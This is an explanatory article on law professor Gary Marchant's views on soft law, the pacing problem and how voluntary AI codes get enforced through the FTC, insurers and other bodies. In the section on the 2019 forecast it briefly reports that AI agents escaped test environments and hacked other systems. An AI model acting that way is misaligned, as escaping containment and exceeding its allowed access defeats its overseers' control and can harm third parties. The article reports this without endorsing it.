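# Gary Marchant on soft law and liability for AI and emerging technologies

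## Gary Marchant and the gap between technology and law

Gary Marchant is a law professor at Arizona State University (ASU) who studies how societies can govern technologies that change faster than the law. He has written on genetic testing, nanotechnology, blockchain, self-driving vehicles and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. His central argument is that legislatures, regulators and courts fall behind these technologies, and that voluntary standards and codes of conduct will have to fill much of the gap.

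### From genetics to technology law

Marchant trained first as a scientist, earning a doctorate in genetics at the University of British Columbia in 1986. In 1990 he received degrees in law and public policy from Harvard, where he finished first in a law class of 540, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. For the next nine years he practised in the Washington office of the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, mostly in environmental, workplace-safety and administrative law. He represented clients before the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal highway-safety regulator, so he dealt directly with agencies whose slowness he later wrote about. He also worked on lawsuits over defective products and toxic exposures.

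Marchant joined ASU in 1999 and two years later began leading its Center for Law, Science and Technology (ASU News, *Regents' Professor is leading scholar of law, policy and science*). He is still faculty director of the center, which is now called the Center for Law, Science and Innovation. It dates from 1984, and *Exploring the intersection of law and technology* (ASU News, 2024) calls it the first of its kind at an American law school.

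The law school also hosts the annual conference on Governance of Emerging Technologies and Science, or GETS, which first met in May 2013. Marchant told ASU News, in *Emerging technology, ethics and the law* (2023), that the idea came to him while he was visiting Wendell Wallach, a scholar at Yale. The two had noticed that people trying to govern different technologies kept running into similar problems but seldom met. The 2023 meeting had 22 sessions and more than 100 speakers. The programme for Sandra Day O'Connor College of Law's *Governance of Emerging Technologies and Science* (2025) included carbon storage, gene-edited crops and a panel on AI agents moderated by Marchant. The organisers' premise is that lessons from one field often carry over to another. Marchant relies on the same premise in his own work, where he infers much of what he expects of AI governance from nanotechnology and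 biotechnology.

### AI and the practice of law

Marchant did not foresee how important AI would become. About a decade before his 2024 interview with ASU News, a student asked to draft a syllabus for a course on AI law. Marchant reluctantly agreed, though he thought it was a complete waste of time. Five years later, he was looking for the binder containing the syllabus because he had to teach the course.

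By then Marchant had also begun to write about AI in legal practice. His CV lists a 2017 article, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Legal Practice*, in a magazine of the American Bar Association (ABA). By 2024 he was telling Reuters that within five years nobody could be a successful lawyer without using AI. *Law Schools Are Preparing For AI's Takeover Of The Legal Profession* (Zaretsky, 2024) reprinted the remark. The prediction can't be fully judged until 2029. He advises students to use AI as a personal assistant or co-author on their papers, but not to have it do all the work. He says he now gets very few poor papers, but this is a teacher's impression, and AI could be improving students' prose without improving their understanding.

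Marchant's ABA posts have been in his older specialities. His CV lists him as vice-chair of a committee on environmental and natural resources regulation since 2016 and, earlier, as newsletter editor for a science committee of the environmental section. His work on AI for the legal profession has been mainly with the courts. He joined Arizona's steering committee on AI and the courts in 2024, and he lectures to judges around the country.

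### Hard law, soft law and private standards

Hard law means binding statutes, regulations and treaties that public authorities can enforce. For example, the 1990 amendments to the US Clean Air Act put legal duties on states whose air fails federal health standards.

Marchant (2019), in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, defines soft law as instruments that set substantive expectations but that government cannot directly enforce. Examples include codes of conduct, professional guidelines and statements of principle. In 2017, researchers meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on 23 principles for AI, which no one can go to court to enforce as such. One of them is that people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm.

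A private standard is a more exacting kind of soft law, a technical or management specification written by a non-government body. It is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. IEEE, a large engineering society, began work on one called P7001, which covers the transparency of autonomous systems. Besides studying such documents, Marchant has since 2020 chaired an IEEE group that is drafting a recommended practice for how organisations should govern their use of AI.

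### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is the gap that opens when a technology develops faster than legislatures, regulators and courts can respond. The phrase is the subtitle of a 2011 book, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, which Marchant edited with two ASU colleagues, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. The book came out of a research project funded by the National Science Foundation, according to the ASU News article *Professors co-edit book about lag between technology development, oversight*.

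Half of the argument is that technology is accelerating. For decades, engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years. The cost of sequencing DNA fell about 100,000-fold in a decade, and GenBank, a public database of DNA sequences, grew from 606 entries in 1982 to more than 108 million in 2009. These numbers show that the technologies advanced quickly, but they are weaker evidence of strain on the law, because a chip with twice as many transistors does not raise twice as many legal questions.

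The other half is about institutions, which Marchant thinks have been slowing down. Legislatures can take up only a few of the issues before them in any session, and an issue often gets priority only after a disaster. After they act, they may not return to the subject for decades. Agencies must support each new rule with far more analysis than they once did, partly so that it survives a challenge in court. Administrative lawyers call the result "ossification". Courts follow precedent by design, and one case can take years. Marchant grants that researchers dispute the extent and causes of ossification, but he has no doubt that the legal burden on agencies has grown.

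His clearest illustration is the Delaney Clause of 1958, in which Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. At the time, scientists thought carcinogens were rare. They soon learned that at least half of all chemicals could cause cancer in animals at very high doses, and that nearly all food contains traces of possible carcinogens. The FDA and the EPA tried to exempt trivial risks, but judges told them that only Congress could change the rule, and Congress did not do so until 1996.

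The Clean Air Act amendments ran into a similar problem much sooner. Congress set tiers of increasingly heavy duties for states with too much ozone in their air and tied the tiers to the ozone limit then in force, even though the statute required the EPA to review that limit every five years. When the agency changed the limit in 1997, the tiers no longer made sense, and a complicated series of lawsuits and revised rules followed.

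In both episodes, an existing law had become outdated. Marchant also worries about technologies that get no law of their own. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he recalls discussions 15 years earlier in which some participants insisted that only hard law could govern nanotechnology. The United States still had no statute or regulation specific to nanotechnology when he wrote.

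### Why AI is a poor fit for regulation

Marchant has several reasons besides speed for doubting that regulators can handle AI. He opens his 2019 paper with a tweet in which Elon Musk called for regulating AI "like we do food, drugs, aircraft & cars". Each of those has an agency responsible for the safety of a fairly definite class of product. AI is used in every industry, so nearly every agency has some responsibility for it, and someone has to coordinate them. Many concerns about AI also fall outside health, safety and the environment, where regulators have experience and legal powers. Marchant's examples include unemployment, biased algorithms, relationships between people and machines, and existential risk from a future superintelligence. The risks and benefits are uncertain, which makes it hard to write rules in advance. Governments competing for an industry also hesitate to burden it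 with regulation.

That last reason differs in kind from the others. A government that holds back because it fears losing ground to China has chosen not to regulate, rather than failed to keep up with the technology, and it might change its mind.

In *Regulating Machine Learning*, Marchant (2023) describes a further problem specific to systems that learn. The FDA's approval process for medical devices assumes that a product stays as it was when approved, but a learning system may keep changing. The agency recognized this and explored a more flexible scheme for certifying software in advance, but concluded in 2022 that its existing statute did not allow one. This is better evidence for the pacing problem than any growth curve, because the regulator understood the technology and had a possible remedy but could not use it. The existing process still worked to some extent, however, and the FDA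 had approved more than 500 devices using AI by then.

For these reasons, Marchant thought it "safe to say" in 2019 that comprehensive regulation of AI was some time off, barring a disaster, and in 2023 he expected no major statute from Congress soon. He has been right about Congress, which had three major proposals on frontier AI before it in early December 2026 but had passed none into law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The European Union, though, has enacted its AI Act, which was still a draft when Marchant described it in 2023, so the obstacles he lists do not stop every legislature.

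### The precautionary principle

If law always lags behind technology, one response is the precautionary principle, which holds that protective action should not wait for scientific certainty about a risk. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a mild version, under which governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Stronger versions require developers to prove that their technology is safe.

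Marchant criticized the precautionary principle through much of the 2000s. His CV lists a 2001 article calling it an "unprincipled" approach to biotechnology, a 2004 book with Kenneth Mossman on its use in the European Union's courts, *Arbitrary & Capricious*, and the "con" side of a 2009 debate on whether it makes people safer. He objects that the principle doesn't specify how much evidence of harm should trigger action, or how much action to take, so officials and judges can treat similar risks differently under the same principle. He also objects that it neglects the danger of going without a technology. A country that bans a genetically modified crop avoids the crop's risks but keeps the risks of the farming it would have replaced. Marchant was lead author of a 2013 report on what the principle means for feeding current and future generations.

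Defenders can answer that vagueness is common in good law. "Reasonable care" is also vague, and judges have worked out what it means case by case. On this view, the principle settles who should bear the burden of uncertainty and leaves the details to ordinary judgment. The European Commission supplied some of those details in its 2000 guidance, under which officials were to keep precautionary measures proportionate and consistent, compare the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and revise the measures as the science developed. That largely answers the complaint about forgone benefits, at least on paper. It does less to answer the complaint about inconsistency, which concerns what courts and agencies did in practice.

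Marchant does not apply this critique directly to AI. He never mentions the precautionary principle when he explains, in his 2019 paper, why traditional regulation suits AI badly, and the publications on it in his CV concern subjects such as crops, radiation and mobile phones. His argument about AI still resembles the critique. A precautionary regulator would impose rules early because AI's effects are uncertain, but Marchant expects that uncertainty to make early rules miss their target. He still thinks AI should be governed, and writes that "something more will be needed," by which he means soft law.

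### Whether the law needs to keep up

Some scholars doubt that the gap is a problem. The programme for Sandra Day O'Connor College of Law's *Governance of Emerging Technologies and Science* conference in May 2026 included a talk by Ali Ekber Cinar of McGill University on whether law is truly unable to keep up. Dickinson (2026) goes further in *Law Proofing the Future*, arguing that "the law must not chase" technology, however fast it moves.

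Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, observes that people greeted the printing press, the elevator and the chatbot first with wonder, then with fear, then with calls for legislation. He argues that laws written in response to such fear tend to age badly, because legislators must guess where a technology is going, with input from established firms. The rules can then lock in early designs and keep out newcomers. Delay gives the questions time to settle before anyone codifies an answer. Meanwhile, the general law of injury, contract and crime, including fraud, already applies without amendment.

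Dickinson and Marchant both rely on ossification, but Marchant treats slow agencies as a reason to look for instruments outside government, while Dickinson treats them as a reason not to write technology-specific rules, since nobody will fix them later. Marchant's own examples fit Dickinson's reading rather well. The Delaney Clause and the ozone ladder failed because Congress had written them so tightly. A plain duty to keep additives reasonably safe could have accommodated the new toxicology without another vote.

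American agencies' recent dealings with AI also suggest that how generally Congress worded a law matters more than how old the law is. Marchant reports that the Federal Trade Commission has used its general power over unfair and deceptive practices, along with decades-old credit laws, against AI products, and has made companies destroy algorithms. The FDA, working under a more specific statute, had to abandon its new scheme.

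Marchant has conceded a good deal of this. He wrote for the Carnegie Council that legislatures often enact hard law before people understand the subject or agree about it. In 2024 he told ASU News that he did not want Congress even to try to write a legal framework for AI, because any statute "would be obsolete by the time the ink dries", and that courts would end up deciding the legal questions over several years. The two men still disagree about how much general law can do in the meantime. It can address a fraud or an injury if somebody sues and the ruling comes while it still matters. In the 2001 Microsoft antitrust case, the appeals court was judging conduct six years old and remarked that this was like an eternity in the computer industry. Other items on Marchant's list are harder to bring to court at all. A worker who loses a job to software, for example, has usually suffered no legal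 wrong.

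## Choosing between legislation and soft law

When existing law does not cover a problem, a government can pass a new law or rely on voluntary rules, known as soft law. Marchant expects most early governance of AI to come from soft law, but in his 2019 paper he calls it a "second best solution" that is often "the only game in town, at least initially".

### What each instrument offers

The main advantage of soft law is speed. A professional body can adopt and revise a code of conduct without the formal rulemaking required of a federal agency. Several groups can try different approaches at once and drop the ones that fail. A voluntary code can also address any concern, including job losses, whereas an agency can act only on subjects the legislature has assigned to it. Companies in many countries can follow the same IEEE standard. Marchant adds that voluntary programmes sometimes get companies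 and their critics to cooperate rather than fight.

Most of soft law's weaknesses follow from its lack of enforcement. Irresponsible companies stay out, so it has the least effect on the firms that most need restraint. Some companies adopt principles only to look as though they are dealing with a problem. Many codes are too vague for anyone to measure compliance, and the public finds them less reassuring than regulation. Marchant thinks some vagueness is unavoidable because people drafting a voluntary code face the same uncertainty as legislators, though they can correct mistakes more easily.

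Soft law is not always faster than legislation. According to Brookings' *Soft law as a complement to AI regulation*, technical standards can take years to develop. Marchant's IEEE group has been drafting its recommended practice since 2020. In the meantime, the European Union proposed its AI Act in 2021 and adopted it in 2024.

Marchant thinks governments should regulate particular uses of AI where that is feasible. In a podcast interview, Carnegie Council's *Approches non contraignantes de la gouvernance de l'IA* (2021), he named facial recognition as a possible starting point for the United States and expected many regulatory programmes to be in place 15 years later. As a rough guide, the Brookings report treats regulation as suited to uses such as self-driving vehicles, where failures can seriously harm people and products take about as long to develop as rules take to write. For fast-changing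 software, a law might require transparency in general terms and leave the details to voluntary standards.

Soft law can also "harden" into regulation as people gain experience with it. Marchant's early AI example is a 2018 California measure supporting the Asilomar AI principles, but it was a legislative resolution that did not require companies to follow them. The lawyer Marco Pasqua gives a stronger example in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, where he traces the EU AI Act's requirements on transparency, accountability and fundamental rights to ethics guidelines that an EU expert group drew up in 2019.

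### Asilomar, nanotechnology and synthetic biology

Marchant's oldest precedent for soft law is a 1975 meeting at Asilomar, where scientists agreed on voluntary guidelines for genetic engineering research. He credits them with pioneering the soft law governance of technology. A year later the US National Institutes of Health issued its own guidelines and made them a condition of its grants, which many of the scientists depended on. The episode is therefore a weaker guide to how companies behave when they pay for their own research, as the large AI developers do.

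Nanotechnology provides much more evidence. It uses materials with structures roughly 1 to 100 nanometres across, which can be stronger or more reactive than the same chemical in bulk. Their risks are often unclear. Marchant recalls a private meeting of US agencies in about 2006 at which every agency expected to rely on soft law at first. They thought it would take ten years to settle the definitions and measurement methods that regulations would need.

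Abbott, Marchant and Corley (2012), in *Soft Law Oversight Mechanisms for Nanotechnology*, reviewed eleven voluntary schemes and found a "mixed record". Many required little, and none monitored compliance to any significant degree or gave companies strong incentives to comply. One of the more successful was a risk-assessment method that the chemical company DuPont developed with the group Environmental Defense. People downloaded it about 10,000 times, and the standards body ISO built it into a standard, but little information was available about its practical effects. The European Commission planned to revise its voluntary research code every two years but had not done so four years after adopting it, which counts against the claim that soft law is easy to update.

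The EPA's Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program is an example of a regulator asking companies for voluntary help. The agency held its first public meeting on the idea in June 2005 and launched the programme in January 2008. It asked companies to report what they already knew about their materials, including hazards, exposure, uses and safety practices, and invited them to help produce new test data in a second, in-depth part.

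According to EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009), officials approached more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations. Abbott and colleagues recount that by the time the programme closed in December 2009, 31 companies had reported on 132 materials and only four had joined the in-depth part. About 90% of the nanoscale materials likely to be on the US market went unreported. Coverage looks better when counted by chemical, because many materials are variants of one substance; the submissions covered 28 of the 91 chemicals that the agency thought companies were probably selling in nanoscale form. Very few submissions included studies of toxicity or of what happens to the material in the environment, which the agency needed to judge the risks.

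The interim report still called the programme a success. The companies that stayed out saw little benefit in taking part and worried about drawing attention from regulators, activists and journalists. Some were unsure how the agency would use their data, and others did not want to label their products as nanotechnology. Marchant (2014), in *‘Soft Law’ Mechanisms for Nanotechnology*, acknowledged that participation in such programmes had been disappointing.

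The EPA eventually issued a binding rule in January 2017. According to the EPA's *Control of Nanoscale Materials under the Toxic Substances Control Act*, companies had to report the identity, production volume, uses and exposures of their nanoscale materials, along with any health and safety data they held. The agency had asked volunteers for largely the same information nine years earlier. The rule contradicts Marchant's 2021 statement that the United States had no hard law specific to nanotechnology, and his own 2012 article with Abbott and Corley had listed earlier binding rules on carbon nanotubes. He may have meant only that there was no comprehensive nanotechnology statute.

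Meanwhile the agency was using its general powers over new chemicals. Since 2005 it has reviewed more than 160 notices for new nanoscale materials, limited uses, required protective equipment and ordered tests. The most definite controls therefore came from an old, broadly worded statute, as one would expect from Dickinson's argument for general law.

Synthetic biology, in which researchers design and build genetic material, offers a narrower precedent. In 2009 a group of companies that make DNA to order agreed to screen customers and check orders for dangerous sequences. The US government issued voluntary screening guidance the next year. Companies could act before any legislature did, but the agreement covered only those that joined it. A customer refused by one supplier could try another, so each company that stays out matters more than it would for a code on workplace training, for example.

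Marchant, Abbott and Braden Allenby edited *Innovative Governance Models for Emerging Technologies* (2013), a collection on alternatives to conventional regulation. *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Historical Uses of Soft Law Governance* (Gutierrez, Marchant and Tournas, 2020) drew on case studies of environmental technologies, nanotechnology, information technology and the life sciences. Marchant again summarized the case studies as a "mixed record", with some successes and many failures.

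### Counting the AI programmes

Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, then a researcher at ASU, also carried out a scoping review, a broad search to map what exists on a subject, and found 634 AI soft law programmes published between 2001 and 2019. *How soft law is used in AI governance*, published by Brookings, describes the results. They labelled the programmes using up to 107 variables and themes, such as the type of sponsor and whether the text discussed bias. About 90% dated from 2017 to 2019, and the public sector created 36% of the total, more than either researcher had expected.

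Governments' role varied by region. *Soft law 2.0*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, gives the breakdown. Governments acting alone produced about half of Europe's programmes but only a quarter of those in the United States, where companies and non-profits were about as active. It also divides the programmes by type:

| Type of programme | Number | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recommendations and strategies | 344 | 54% |
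| Principles | 158 | 25% |
| Standards | 60 | 9% |
| Professional guidelines and codes of conduct | 23 | 4% |
| Partnerships | 21 | 3% |
| Certification and voluntary programmes | 16 | 3% |
| Voluntary moratoriums and bans | 12 | 2% |

Nearly four-fifths of the soft law programmes were recommendations, strategies or principles, which companies can endorse without changing much. Only about 30% of all the programmes publicly mentioned any way of implementing or enforcing them.

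Someone drafting a code can use the database to see how others handled the same subject. It cannot show that any programme changed what a company did, because Marchant and Gutierrez counted and classified texts rather than observing behaviour. The 30% figure could be too high or too low, since one organisation may name an ethics committee that never meets and another may have an effective internal process that it has not published. The search also relied mainly on English-language material and stopped at the end of 2019, before the public had chatbots such as ChatGPT.

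### "Soft Law 2.0"

Marchant concluded that soft law was in crisis, with "too many principles and not enough implementation". He and Gutierrez propose what they call Soft Law 2.0, which builds incentives and means of implementation into a programme from the start. Whoever designs a code should work out why a company would follow it and who will check that it does.

Gutierrez has identified three reasons why organisations comply with soft law. A government may issue guidance with the implied threat that binding rules will follow if companies ignore it. An industry may regulate itself to avoid legislation, as American video-game publishers did when they set up their own age-rating system. An organisation may also comply because doing so improves its reputation or protects it against lawsuits.

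The first two reasons depend on a believable threat of legislation. If companies share Marchant's forecast that comprehensive regulation is a long way off, the soft law he prefers is less likely to work. The third reason may be weaker for AI. Marchant wrote for the Carnegie Council that guidelines work better when every company gains from following them, for example because its products then work with everyone else's. Following AI guidelines may instead mean giving up profitable practices, such as manipulating users.

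Marchant and Gutierrez (2023) call soft law "agile and effective" in the subtitle of *Soft Law 2.0*. Their database offers some evidence that it is agile, since organisations produced hundreds of programmes in three years, but it doesn't test whether those programmes were effective.

### Critics of soft law

Some scholars think AI needs binding law from the outset. Marchant's 2019 paper cites two of them, Paul Nemitz, a European Commission official, and Frank Pasquale, an American law professor. Nemitz argues that elected legislatures should make enforceable rules for AI that affects fundamental rights or democracy, and that ethics codes cannot replace those rules. Pasquale wants every robot to be traceable to the person or company responsible for it. A voluntary code would do little to achieve this, because owners with a lot to hide would have good reason to ignore it.

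Pasqua, who broadly favours soft law, adds that only hard law can prohibit unlawful surveillance, give victims a remedy and determine who is criminally liable. Soft law would have these limits even if every voluntary programme had good incentives and monitoring.

Others suspect, with some evidence, that industry uses soft law to write its own rules. In 2017 the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, published AI principles in which it promoted "voluntary, industry-led" standards. Marchant replies that self-regulation is only one kind of soft law and that governments lead many programmes. He also notes that European policymakers who dismiss soft law use a good deal of it themselves, and that the EU's proposed AI law included codes of conduct for lower-risk uses. This answers the complaint about who writes the rules better than the complaint about enforcement, since a company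 can ignore a government's guidelines as easily as a trade association's.

Critics also worry that voluntary programmes delay legislation. When Wendell Wallach asked whether companies could use soft law to block effective regulation, Marchant replied "absolutely". He defends soft law on the grounds that waiting for legislation would leave people unprotected for years. But a government can start drafting binding rules while a voluntary programme runs. Richard Denison, a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, recalled that a diverse group of stakeholders had urged the EPA to do this with its nanotechnology programme, and to limit the basic part to six months. The agency ran the programme without drafting binding rules alongside it. It is impossible to know how much sooner a rule would otherwise have come, but the nine-year gap makes the critics' concern reasonable. The EU's record is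 more encouraging, since the Commission proposed binding rules only two years after its expert group wrote voluntary guidelines.

The project's funding may also make critics wary. Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael (2021), introducing a special issue on AI and soft law, disclose that the articles came from an ASU project funded by the Charles Koch Foundation. Charles Koch is an industrialist who has long supported campaigns for less regulation. Two contributors from the affiliated Charles Koch Institute recommended hard law for government use of facial recognition and soft law for commercial use. According to a disclaimer in the issue, the funder had no role in designing the research, analysing data or deciding to publish. Marchant and his co-authors were also calling for stronger soft law in 2012, before the project began, in work funded by the US Department of Energy.

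### The 2019 forecast

In 2019, Marchant predicted that comprehensive regulation of AI was some time off unless a disaster provoked a drastic and badly designed response. He gave no date, but elsewhere in the paper he expected only "sporadic piecemeal" regulation over the next few years.

The forecast held if read narrowly, because the EU did not adopt its AI Act until 2024. Marchant also correctly expected in 2021 that the proposed Act would take two or three years to become binding. But the Act casts serious doubt on the reasoning behind the forecast, because the EU faced the same obstacles and legislated without waiting for a disaster.

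Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able under the Act to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their market access and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). Citing Bloomberg, Reuters reported in December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). If they are right, the EU will have shown that a legislature can pass a comprehensive AI law,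 but that the law can miss an important new risk within two years.

Marchant's forecast has been more accurate in the United States. In 2021 he doubted that the country would get an "AI Regulatory Statute" or an "AI Regulatory Agency", because such proposals are made but never adopted. Three pending proposals focus on frontier AI, the most capable systems, rather than on every use of AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, but Transformer describes large differences between them. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

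States have so far moved faster than Congress and passed more rules. Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 and California passed one on frontier AI in 2025, though a December 2025 executive order seeks to limit what states can do. The result is close to the gradual build-up of separate rules that Marchant predicted.

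## Getting voluntary rules followed and coordinated

Most voluntary AI programmes have published no enforcement plan, so Marchant proposes indirect enforcement, in which other organisations penalise a company for ignoring a voluntary rule. An insurer might refuse to cover the company, or a customer might buy elsewhere. Companies also face hundreds of overlapping codes, and Marchant and Wendell Wallach have proposed a committee to coordinate them.

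### Who can enforce a voluntary rule

A company can itself enforce the codes it adopts. Marchant suggests that a board ask a committee of directors, or a separate ethics committee, to make sure staff follow them. Such a committee can see records that outsiders cannot, and the board can replace executives. But directors may not want to put a code ahead of profits. Universities have similar power over their researchers through annual reviews.

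Certifiers and customers can put outside pressure on companies to follow voluntary rules. A certifier can refuse or withdraw a certificate, but this matters only if someone requires the certificate. Wallach and Marchant (2018), in *An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI*, give the example of ISO 9001, a quality management certificate. Many governments and large corporations require their suppliers to meet such standards, so a company without the certificate loses access to large markets. Suppliers can also put pressure on their customers. In his 2021 Carnegie Council interview, Marchant recalled companies that worried about misuse of their products and began enforcing voluntary rules through their supply chains. He thought AI developers might do the same.

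Marchant has particularly high hopes for insurers. After the asbestos lawsuits, liability insurers became wary of technologies with unknown and possibly unlimited risks. Some would cover companies handling nanomaterials only if they adopted a risk-management programme, which often meant following a voluntary standard. Marchant said in 2021 that insurers could impose this condition "instantly", long before regulators were ready. He also said, without giving figures, that it had a huge impact on the way many companies handled the materials.

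Research funders can require grantees to follow a code, and journals can require the same of authors. Marchant's example is stem-cell research, where scientists must follow the field's international guidelines to publish in the *Nature* journals. This works because academic scientists need publications. Large AI developers don't need grants, and they can announce results on their own websites instead of in journals.

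The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the only one of these enforcers with government power. Wallach and Marchant explain that it has general authority over unfair and deceptive practices and has come to treat breaking a public commitment as deception, even if the commitment was to follow a voluntary code. They suggest that AI companies sign a code on the understanding that the FTC will pursue those that break it.

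### A broken pledge

Suppose an AI company publicly promises to follow a code that requires outside experts to test every new model for dangerous abilities, but then releases a model that no outside expert has tested.

To bring a deception case, the FTC would need the published promise and proof, perhaps from internal emails, that no test took place. It would also have to show that the promise was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them. The agency usually obtains an order rather than a fine for a first violation, but it can seek fines if the company later breaks the order.

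If a company broke the code, a business customer whose contract included it could also cancel or sue. An insurer that had made testing a condition of coverage could contest a claim, and an injured person could cite the breach as evidence of carelessness. But they would first have to find out about the breach, and outsiders can seldom see whether a company ran a test. A good auditor or a whistleblower may therefore matter more than the size of the penalty.

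If the company had never pledged anything, the FTC would have no deception case. It could still call the release unfair, but it would have to prove a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits did not outweigh. A company that promises nothing therefore faces less risk from the FTC than one that promises a lot and falls short, though insurers and customers could still demand that it follow the code.

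California has partly dealt with this through SB 53, its law on frontier AI. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, explain that the law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. But developers still write their own promises, and it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation.

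### How well companies have kept their promises

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company offers rewards for finding flaws. They then searched for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

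These scores depend as much on what companies disclosed as on what they did. A company may guard its model weights well and have good security reasons for not describing how, and most of the commitments did not require it to publish anything. The scores also can't show what companies would have done without signing. The White House had set up no way to monitor the commitments, so they lacked the kind of mechanism Marchant wants in every programme.

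It is easier to check whether a company has published a document. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 20 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing the most severe risks from their models. Eight had not done so, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

Stelling and colleagues graded 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The low scores are partly expected, since those industries have had decades of practice. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so stronger promises are feasible.

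The wording of the frameworks is a bigger problem for indirect enforcement. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, so it would be hard to prove that a company had broken such a promise. The frameworks also contained little evidence of the internal enforcers Marchant has in mind. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero.

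Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since diluted or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their systems approached danger limits, according to seven reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Some of these companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. The reviewers graded nine companies on evidence up to June 2026.

Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+. As Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out, the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which got a failing grade, objected that the approach penalises companies that release their models openly. These are reasons to treat the grades with caution, but anyone can check the finding about pause pledges by comparing the companies' old and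 new policies. That finding also reveals a loophole in the FTC approach, because a company that openly rewrites a promise before having to keep it may not have deceived anyone.

### The FTC and insurers in practice

The FTC brings cases over "AI-washing", meaning false or exaggerated claims about AI. In May 2026 it filed its thirteenth such case since 2024, according to DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026). Seven of the last eight concerned claims made to other businesses.

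The penalties can be small in practice. The FTC accused the startup Air AI of taking millions of dollars from entrepreneurs and small businesses with deceptive claims about earnings and refunds. The settlement included an $18 million judgment, but the company and its operators could not pay it, so the operators will pay $50,000, CFO Dive reported. The FTC also banned them from selling business opportunities, which may matter more than the payment.

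These cases show that the FTC will act on false statements about AI, but they involved sales claims rather than promises to follow a safety code. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes a "dual approach" in which the FTC still pursues deceptive claims but has cut back on cases about what AI products can do.

A closer test of Marchant's idea began in 2026. On September 30, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers (SecurityWeek, *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers*, 2026). The investigation covers alleged unfair or deceptive acts, but early reports did not identify the conduct at issue (Bot Mutiny, *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks*, 2026).

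In October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. According to International Business Times' *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), it asked for marketing materials and internal documents. Investigators can use these to compare what each company told the public with what its staff knew. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, argues that the investigation could turn voluntary safety statements into evidence. That would be close to what Wallach and Marchant had in mind in 2018, though an investigation does not establish that anyone broke the law.

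Insurers have given Marchant less support, and some are trying to avoid AI risks altogether. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. An insurer that excludes AI has no reason to check how a client manages it. The client may become more careful because it would have to pay for any harm itself, but the insurer isn't making it follow a code.

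There are also signs of the behaviour Marchant predicted. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup launched in 2025, has written a standard for AI agents and combines insurance with audits against that standard. This resembles the nanotechnology precedent, but one specialist insurer can do little to make a whole industry follow voluntary rules.

### The governance coordinating committee

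Marchant and Wallach were working on the coordination problem by 2013 and set out their solution in *Coordinating Technology Governance* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2015). In nanotechnology, government agencies, think tanks, standards bodies and the sponsors of voluntary schemes had held separate meetings on the same questions. Marchant and Wallach thought these efforts might have made a real difference if someone had connected them.

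They proposed a governance coordinating committee for each emerging technology. They compare it to an orchestra conductor, who plays no instrument but keeps the players together. The committee would make no binding rules and would leave regulators' powers alone. In their 2018 paper they gave it seven functions:

| Function | What the committee would do |
|---|---|
| Clearinghouse | Collect all significant programmes and proposals in one place |
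| Gap monitoring | Look for gaps, overlaps and inconsistencies among them |
| Early warning | Point out new problems that no programme covers |
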